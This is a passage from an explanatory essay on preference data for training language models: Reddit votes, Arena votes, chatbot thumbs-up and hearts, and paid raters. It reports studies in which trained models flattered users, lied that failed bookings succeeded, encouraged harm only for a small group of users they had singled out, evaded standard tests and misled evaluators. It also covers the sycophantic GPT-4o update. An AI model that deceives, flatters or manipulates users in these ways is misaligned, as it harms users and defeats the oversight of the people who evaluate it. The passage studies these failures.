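Readers can vote only on comments they see, and earlier votes help determine which ones they see. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan studied Reddit Answers, which uses AI to combine Reddit comments into a single response. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and found that the system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It also favoured formal, directive language over personal experience. Reddit Answers is a search tool, so the study does not measure the effect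 of preference training, but a reward model trained on vote counts could carry forward the same advantage for comments that were prominent early.

### Herding

A comment with a high score might gain more votes because of the score or because the comment is good. To separate these explanations, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly raised or lowered the initial ratings of comments on a news site and watched how later readers voted. They published the experiment in *Science* in 2013. According to MIT News, it lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers could not name the site, but Aral said it worked similarly to Reddit.

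*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that artificially raising a comment's initial rating increased its final score by 25%. Lowering the rating had no clear overall effect, because some readers followed the negative rating while others corrected it. Tracking the same users over time produced little evidence that the artificial upvotes had merely attracted more generous voters, so at least part of the effect came from people changing how they voted.

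SHP's timing rule does not remove herding. Suppose two equally good comments would each have reached a score of 40, but lucky early votes lift one of them to 50. If that comment was posted later, SHP labels it as preferred. Requiring the preferred comment to have twice the other's score would exclude this pair, since 50 is only 1.25 times 40. This filter protects against herding of average size, but some comments may have gained much more.

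If early votes are random, herding adds noise to the labels, which makes preferences harder to learn but doesn't favour any side. Herding can bias the labels if early voters differ from later ones. For example, if a subreddit's most committed members read new comments first, their tastes would influence the labels out of proportion to their numbers.

### What readers reward

SHP uses upvotes as a measure of helpfulness, but readers may also upvote a comment because it is funny or expresses a view they share. Voting takes almost no effort, nobody has to check a claim first, and a joke is easier to appreciate than a careful answer about employment law. SHP's posts all date from before 2023, and few voters can have imagined that their votes would be used to train a language model.

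The audit of SHP by Movva and colleagues is consistent with this. After controlling for length, they found that offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised a comment's win rate by 10 points. A definitive, unqualified answer added 8 points, informal language added 7, and a witty joke or one-liner in place of advice added 3. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so voters may behave differently on those.

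Training could amplify these preferences considerably. If a 10-point effect means comments with a trait win 55% of pairs and lose 45%, the exact solution from the first section would raise the share of a model's answers with that trait from 10% to about 45% at β = 0.1. The 3-point effect would raise the share with jokes from 10% to about 17%. Real training would usually produce smaller increases.

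One commenter in the sugar thread mentions living in Brazil and working as a pastry chef, which helps readers judge the advice, but a model that learns the preference for anecdotes has to invent such experience. In one example from *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), someone asks for feminist books and a model trained on Reddit data replies, "I'm not really a book person". Kumar and colleagues trained their models with SFT on Reddit comments as well as with preference pairs, so the persona may not come from the votes.

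### Different communities, different votes

Subreddits on the same subject can reward different answers. r/History and r/AskHistorians receive similar questions, but r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources. Li and colleagues found that their model gave most weight to sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance and to supportiveness in r/raisedbynarcissists. But individual effects can be small. The correlation between verbosity and votes was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs.

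Kumar and colleagues collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about politics, gender, finance, history and science. They used SHP's timing rule and kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many votes as the loser. They write that the same two comments would receive vastly different votes in r/AskALiberal and r/Conservative. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from models trained with and without the subreddit's name, not from posting identical comments in both places.

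Adding the subreddit's name improved a reward model's predictions only slightly, from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. The name mattered more when the researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write answers. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. When the model was given the name of a random subreddit from the same group, its political answers won only 41% of comparisons with the answers it wrote when given the correct name. The figure would have been about 50% if the name had made no difference.

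One r/Conservative user asked for a news source that was right about 90% of the time. The model trained without subreddit names recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, among others. The model trained with the names suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The human judges unanimously thought the second list was more likely to get upvotes in r/Conservative. Many of the judges were not regular members of the subreddits they assessed, so they were partly guessing at what those communities would like.

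Someone who combines these votes without recording their subreddits gives more weight to the communities that supply more pairs. In Kumar and colleagues' training data, r/SandersForPresident supplies 11,551 pairs and r/Conservative 2,937. A model can still learn some of the differences between communities without subreddit names, because a question often reveals its subreddit. Kumar and colleagues found that the names helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question.

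### The case for upvotes

Upvotes provide millions of comparisons without the need to recruit raters, and the questions come from people with real problems. One person in SHP needed to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds by the end of the weekend and had been using tweezers. A commenter suggested an enzyme that loosens the connective tissue in citrus fruit. A paid worker would be unlikely to invent this question or to know whether the answer was good. Specialist communities attract people who do know, but according to Stanford's documentation, the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, and most comments cite no sources.

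Forum votes may also reward flattery less than ratings from the person who asked the question do. Most voters are bystanders, who gain nothing when a comment praises someone else. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred critical comments that emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the opposite. They describe the Reddit preference as anti-sycophantic. Some of this preference may come from r/changemyview, where people explicitly ask for disagreement and which supplies 11% of SHP's pairs. Bystanders can still reward comments that flatter the whole community by repeating what its members already believe.

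Li and colleagues argue that votes reveal tastes that people might hide from a researcher. An annotator asked to recommend something relaxing to watch might choose *Planet Earth* over *Love Island* because it seems more respectable. The researchers do not test this example, but they do show that votes contain information that an AI judge lacks. GPT-4o picked the higher-scoring comment only 57.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for their best model trained on votes. Some of what that model learned was short-lived, since its accuracy fell to 69.3% when they trained it on data from 2022 and tested it on January 2023.

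Li's and Kumar's teams both used Reddit archives from early 2023, which they describe as the last publicly available licensed data of this kind. Newer votes can be a commercial product. Stack Overflow, for example, offers AI developers more than 58 million questions and answers, along with "feedback signals from users and moderators".

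## Votes and thumbs-up from chatbot users

Unlike most Reddit voters, chatbot users judge answers to their own questions. Developers collect these judgements in two main ways. On a comparison site such as Arena, the user sees two answers and picks the better one. Inside a product such as ChatGPT, the user sees one answer and can press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither.

### Who votes, and what they get for it

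Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. Two anonymous models answer each visitor's prompt. When the site was called LMArena, it described this anonymity as a way to reduce bias. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving one score to each AI model instead of one to each response, and publishes the scores as a leaderboard.

Arena gives voters free access to leading models, and it gives AI companies a public ranking and a supply of real prompts. It also sells a service to companies, and its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (2026) that this service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million. The announcement also lists more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, so most conversations end without a vote.

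Arena's visitors are not representative of the public. They are disproportionately software developers, and they like puzzles and maths problems, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). One released set of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Prompts cannot exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out most questions about long documents. Visitors also repeat their own and each other's prompts, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

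A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it does not provide the comparison between responses that the Bradley–Terry model requires. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict the chance of a positive reaction, or use Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses marked good or bad.

Few users react to a chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the "Love" reaction in Meta's AI chatbot, a heart that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. These reactions give the developer free labels from real use but bring users no obvious benefit.

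### What Arena votes reward

Movva and colleagues included Arena in the audit described in the previous sections. After controlling for length, they found that Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, raised an answer's win rate by 19 points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect they found on Arena. Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions lowered it by 14 points, and this effect remained when they left out every pair containing an explicit refusal. Voters also liked an informal tone and flippant jokes. Because the audit covers only subjective questions, it leaves out much of the maths and coding that Arena's visitors ask about.

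Voters penalize models for refusing toxic requests as well as harmless ones. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals, they found models correctly declining toxic requests while the other model often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. This is hardly surprising, since the voters had made the requests themselves and the people whom the answers might harm had no vote.

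### Flipping a thousand labels

To find out what models learn from these votes, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether reward models give the best response the highest score. The reward model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions. Guessing would have been right on 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

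They then found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused and the other complied. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained the reward model. Safety accuracy rose as they flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% at 1,000. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

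The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the experiment shows that the labels caused much of the problem and that a developer can find the ones responsible. It also helps explain why Ivison and colleagues saw safety scores fall after training on Arena data. But the repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. The flipped labels also no longer record anyone's preferences. Few people would object to overruling votes for toxic content, but a developer could use the same method to reverse any preference it disliked.

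The researchers also recalculated Arena's rankings with the flipped labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On Arena's scale, a model with a 112-point lead over another wins about 66% of their matches.

### Do voters reward agreement?

Users are sometimes right, so counting how often voters prefer an agreeable answer does not measure their taste for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. On a test set, the model matched the researchers' majority verdict 92% of the time.

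In 12,759 Arena comparisons, users preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons, close to the 60% in the first section's worked example about flattery.

Some of that agreement was deserved, because the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 14.2 points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. The same gap in Community Alignment was −2.3 points, so annotators there slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick the answer they personally like, while a study about values may encourage annotators to judge more carefully. Arena's gap also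 grew from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most consequential.

The researchers argue that these results weaken the theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That is a fair reading of the overall gap of 8.6 points. But Arena's voters rewarded agreement most strongly in some of the cases where a person most needs to be told they are wrong, and an audit that reported only the average would not show this.

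### Training a chatbot to be loved

In an experiment, Meta trained on Love reactions from users of a real product. Han and colleagues chose this reaction partly because it predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages a new user gave a Love reaction was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

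Researchers trained a classifier on a million chatbot messages to predict which ones would receive a heart, and oversampled the hearted ones until they made up a tenth of the data. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied but never reacted to anything. The classifier's average score still had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from users across ten versions of the chatbot.

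The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For all three, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3. They set the weight on the Love reward to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a Love weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

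If the first version received hearts on about 0.1% of its messages, a 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Yet the most visible effect of these rare reactions was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, even with users who never gave a heart.

Helpfulness scores fell further as the Love weight increased, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both trained versions. The Love classifier sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, much as Arena's voters do. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. When they optimized too aggressively for the Love reward, the model began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

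### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

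OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

OpenAI knew that it had added the signal and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but it did not establish that one caused the other. In the first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and expressed no doubt. In the second, more cautious account, it wrote that each change may have contributed, and that it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no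 evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery was likely to pass. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

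Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials went well. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. In its first account, OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

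### A few users who can be manipulated

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what this kind of training could do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of KTO, using other language models to play the users and choose which responses earned a thumbs-up.

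One group of simulated users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. They could not see the failure and reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement. The original model had been safe in nearly all these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

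The researchers then made the therapy simulation more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in the conversation, and gave them that encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned more thumbs-up than any single approach could. A user's messages give the model information about the person who will rate its answer. A model normally has no such information about a paid annotator, so it can only learn what earns high ratings from annotators in general.

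Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the mix. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some simulations, but in the booking simulation the chatbot replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage users.

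Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm, so the experiments cannot show how common such users are, only that a small minority could be enough. Real users can also approve of something they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes people who accepted scripts for personal messages with replies such as "perfect". In about 50 other cases, people sent messages Claude had drafted or coached and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study found that such outcomes were very rare, but a thumbs-up given before the person sent the message would still count as a success.

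Models can also become sycophantic without any user feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training (SFT and everything after it) but present in every version that had been through some of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives figures for each training stage of SmolLM3, a small open model. On open-ended questions, the share of its answers that validated the user rose from 19% to 81% during SFT, then fell to 76% after preference training. The rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 91% to 95% after preference training. The thumbs signal may therefore have strengthened a habit that GPT-4o already had.

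### Competing for Arena votes

A company can fit a model to the preferences of Arena's voters without training on their votes, by entering several versions anonymously and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private entries from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March of that year. Arena published scores only for models that companies released.

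A company gains more from this when its versions' scores vary more widely. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of ten will on average be 1.54s above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87s above it. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These imply s values of about 65 and 27, respectively. In its technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the choice of variance determines the whole result.

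In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that testing several versions of a model and keeping the best score adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. But its simulation used identical models, whose scores differ only by luck, while companies test versions that differ. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, entered two versions of a Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models ranked between them, although the two margins of error overlap slightly.

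LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard's accuracy. But when a company uses Arena to choose which version to release, Arena's voters help decide which version everyone else gets, and therefore its tone and how readily it refuses requests.

LMArena added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter multiple versions. For companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first reply had ignored the main problem, which was that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

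Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example of tuning for Arena. The version that reached second place in April 2025 had been optimised for conversation, and Meta released a different one. Surge AI reported that when a user asked for the time, the model replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no straightforward answer. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in criticising free votes, but the style it described fits the preferences for formatting and informality that Movva and colleagues found.

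Companies can also train on Arena conversations directly. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. They used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
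|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering Arena's prompts but no better at the exam. LMArena objected that an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts cannot replace its voters. This objection weakens any claim about the live leaderboard. The experiment also trained the model on example answers (SFT), not on votes. It shows that adapting a model to Arena's questions is easy, which gives companies a reason to do it, but it doesn't show how many have.

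### The case for asking users

Users have to live with a chatbot's answers, so there is good reason to let them judge it. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what users want. Users also know things an annotator would have to guess, such as whether a recipe worked or a letter sounded like them. OpenAI still described user feedback as often useful after the GPT-4o episode, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

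Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy in which people vote to guide AI towards their values. Arena does let millions of people influence decisions that a few companies would otherwise make alone. But its voters select themselves, can vote as often as they like, and may never use the models trained on their votes. Feedback inside a product does come from its users, but only from the few who react.

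Both methods also record only the preferences of the person asking. If a chatbot refuses to help a user harass a former partner, the user can vote against the refusal without the former partner having any say. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety when deciding whether to release a model. They warn that the score would mostly reward a positive tone if used alone.

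## Paid crowdworkers

A developer that pays for labels can decide who the raters are, what question they answer and how much time they have to answer it, whereas Reddit voters and Arena visitors decide these things for themselves. Paid labels therefore reflect the developer's decisions as well as the workers' tastes. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that labellers often have little say in which values to prioritise, because project managers and clients decide that.

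In two projects from early 2022, Anthropic gave the workers behind HH-RLHF a lot of freedom, while OpenAI screened and trained the contractors behind InstructGPT.

### Hiring the raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic invited US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of these workers produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the people who wrote well and tried varied subjects, on the theory that good writers would also judge answers well. They didn't filter anyone by the quality of their labels.

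The project used about 30 "select" workers, roughly half of them hired through the freelancing site Upwork. A larger pool of MTurk workers mainly did the adversarial part, trying to provoke harmful replies. The project collected about 162,000 comparisons, so a habit shared by a handful of the busiest workers could affect many thousands of labels.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test that candidates took. They had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cut-off of 75% for each, and write good answers to sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this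 because it could not legally hire by demographic group. A test like this screens out careless people, but it also favours those who already share the researchers' judgements.

| | HH-RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 30 select workers and a larger MTurk pool | About 40 contractors |
| Basis of selection | Quality and variety of their conversations | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive prompts |
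| Authors of the prompts | The raters | Mostly OpenAI's customers |
| People who answered the demographic survey | 28 select workers, 115 others | 19 |
| Ethnicity | 68% of select workers and 82% of others White | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White |
| College degree or higher | 71% of select workers, 64% of others | 89% |

Among OpenAI's 19 respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35. None of Anthropic's select workers was over 54. Neither company published results on politics or religion, which would be more useful than age for predicting how someone judges an answer about abortion.

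### Telling them what to prefer

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Anthropic did tell workers that the assistant should be as helpful as a friend or an expert and should not pad its answers with chatter, and that they should not reward it for making things up.

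In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal term "discretion" for the room that such guidance leaves. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The possible replies include one that tells the user to see a doctor and one that says to relax and get some sleep. A rater who cares most about accuracy, one who wants experts involved and one who wants to calm the user could each pick a different reply, and the label would not show why. Buyl and colleagues conclude that HH-RLHF and a similar safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, gave annotators too much discretion, and that annotators often used it arbitrarily.

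Anthropic's only strict instruction was that workers in the adversarial task choose the *more* harmful of two replies. The conversation then continued from that reply. HH-RLHF is sometimes described as having workers pick the less harmful reply, but that preference comes from developers reversing the label for training. Bai and colleagues came to regret asking for the more harmful reply because the conversations got steadily worse, which helped show how badly a model could behave but was less useful for teaching it to behave well. They recommend having workers choose the better reply instead.

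Comparing HH-RLHF with Arena shows the effect of the instruction. In the audit by Movva and colleagues, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points, while on Arena responses lost votes for refusing. In both datasets, the person who judged the reply had also made the request. Anthropic's workers made harmful requests because that was their job and then reported which reply was worse, whereas Arena's visitors presumably wanted an answer. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and the contrast is not evidence that MTurk workers are more law-abiding than Arena's visitors.

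OpenAI changed its instructions to contractors between training and evaluation. When they labelled the training data, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When they evaluated the finished models, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. Under these instructions, a contractor whose own views hadn't changed could rank a fluent answer to a dangerous question first during training and last during evaluation.

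Contractors tagged only about 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as asking for a moral judgement and about 8% as asking for an opinion. Most of their influence on the model's values must therefore have come indirectly, through what they rewarded in stories, summaries and lists of ideas. Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values.

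### How much raters agree

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices on about 63% of roughly 320 examples, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies but without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the test did not obviously make raters more consistent.

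These figures are hard to compare because agreement depends on the material. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations and found that workers who raised difficult subjects received lower agreement scores, because the choice between two replies was harder. Dismissing low scorers would have removed some of the best conversations.

Agreement also depends on the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference and got 61.65% agreement. When it asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement evidently came from people who saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. Splitting the question passes that weighing from the workers to the developer, who must later decide how to trade helpfulness against safety.

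Workers may also disagree because they lack time or knowledge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific assess 900 chatbot answers, with about five people judging each. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32). OpenAI's o3 model came closer to the workers' average, at 0.58. Where o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suggest workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or time for the task.

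Low agreement is a less serious problem for training if the workers' errors are random. Anthropic trained its reward models to predict the workers' choices, yet the largest model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. Its earlier training on other preference data, including forum votes, may have helped. Another likely reason is that careless choices don't consistently favor one kind of response, so they mostly cancel out over many thousands of pairs. Habits that most workers share do not cancel out, so the reward model learns them.

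OpenAI divided its contract labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the preferences the models learned were largely common to all the labelers. But the labelers had all passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the result can't show that the public would have made similar choices.

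### What wins when time is short

Anthropic paid its Upwork workers by the hour and its MTurk workers by the task. It tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate when slow models delayed people, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that paying by the task "incentivized quicker conversations". Someone paid this way earns nothing extra for spending five minutes checking a claim. The select workers came in about equal numbers from the two platforms, but those from MTurk supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

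Workers can quickly see whether an answer is long, fluent, confident or agreeable, but checking whether it is true can take much longer. Workers in a hurry are therefore likely to judge answers by these more visible qualities, and several findings fit this prediction.

Anthropic warned its crowdworkers that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites, and told them to fact-check specific claims and view any link "with great suspicion". The workers still often preferred responses with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but they note that a dead link is about the easiest lie to expose, since checking it takes one click.

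The reward model learned a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologises, admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other pretends to have searched the web and gives a polished explanation with several errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward model scored the second reply much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies by hand, so they may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, in each of its three most confident mistakes on this test set, the model scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Movva and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in the labels, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

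#### Assertiveness

Workers might penalise uncertainty simply because an uncertain answer is less useful. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo designed an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They instructed language models to answer in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowdworkers to mark faults in the answers, such as factual errors and contradictions. They then compared the workers' marks with their own, more careful ones.

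The workers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. A confident tone therefore made false statements look true, as well as making answers pleasant to read. A common remedy is to give workers a checklist that includes accuracy, but the ratings will still favor assertive answers if tone affects the accuracy score too. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

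#### Agreement with the asker

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for flattery in HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the workers' choices from those features. The regression was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, close to the accuracy of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, although each feature's effect was small. Workers were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

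In a second experiment, crowdworkers compared pairs of replies to someone who held one of 266 common misconceptions. One reply agreed with the misconception and the other corrected it, and workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred a helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be ignorance, since workers who share a misconception will think the flattering reply is correct. Better-informed raters would help with that, but a real preference for agreement would need a different remedy.

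Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that Community Alignment's paid annotators slightly favoured pushback on invalid claims about morality and relationships, while Arena's unpaid voters favoured agreement. Payment alone therefore does not make people reward flattery. It may matter more that raters in HH-RLHF, as on Arena, were judging replies to their own messages.

#### Errors that evaluators miss

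In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied what happens after a model has been optimised for approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about long reading passages and others were computer programs. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare how often people approved of an answer with how often it was correct.

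After reinforcement learning, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers about the passages, and its faulty programs were harder to check.

Wen's model misled evaluators without being asked to, whereas Hosking and colleagues had asked their models to sound assertive. Wen's evaluators also had minutes for each answer, more time than much paid labelling allows. But the tasks were hard and had definite answers. An evaluator who can't follow a program may still be able to judge a wedding toast, so the result applies most to subjects in which checking an answer takes longer than the worker has.

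### Does it matter which workers?

Most workers seem to share the habits described so far. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of workers differ, and whether a model picks up the difference. They recruited 1,095 people from the United States and Germany through Prolific and drew everyone's material from the same set of prompts and responses.

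Each person read five prompts, each with a response, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, wrote all the responses. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

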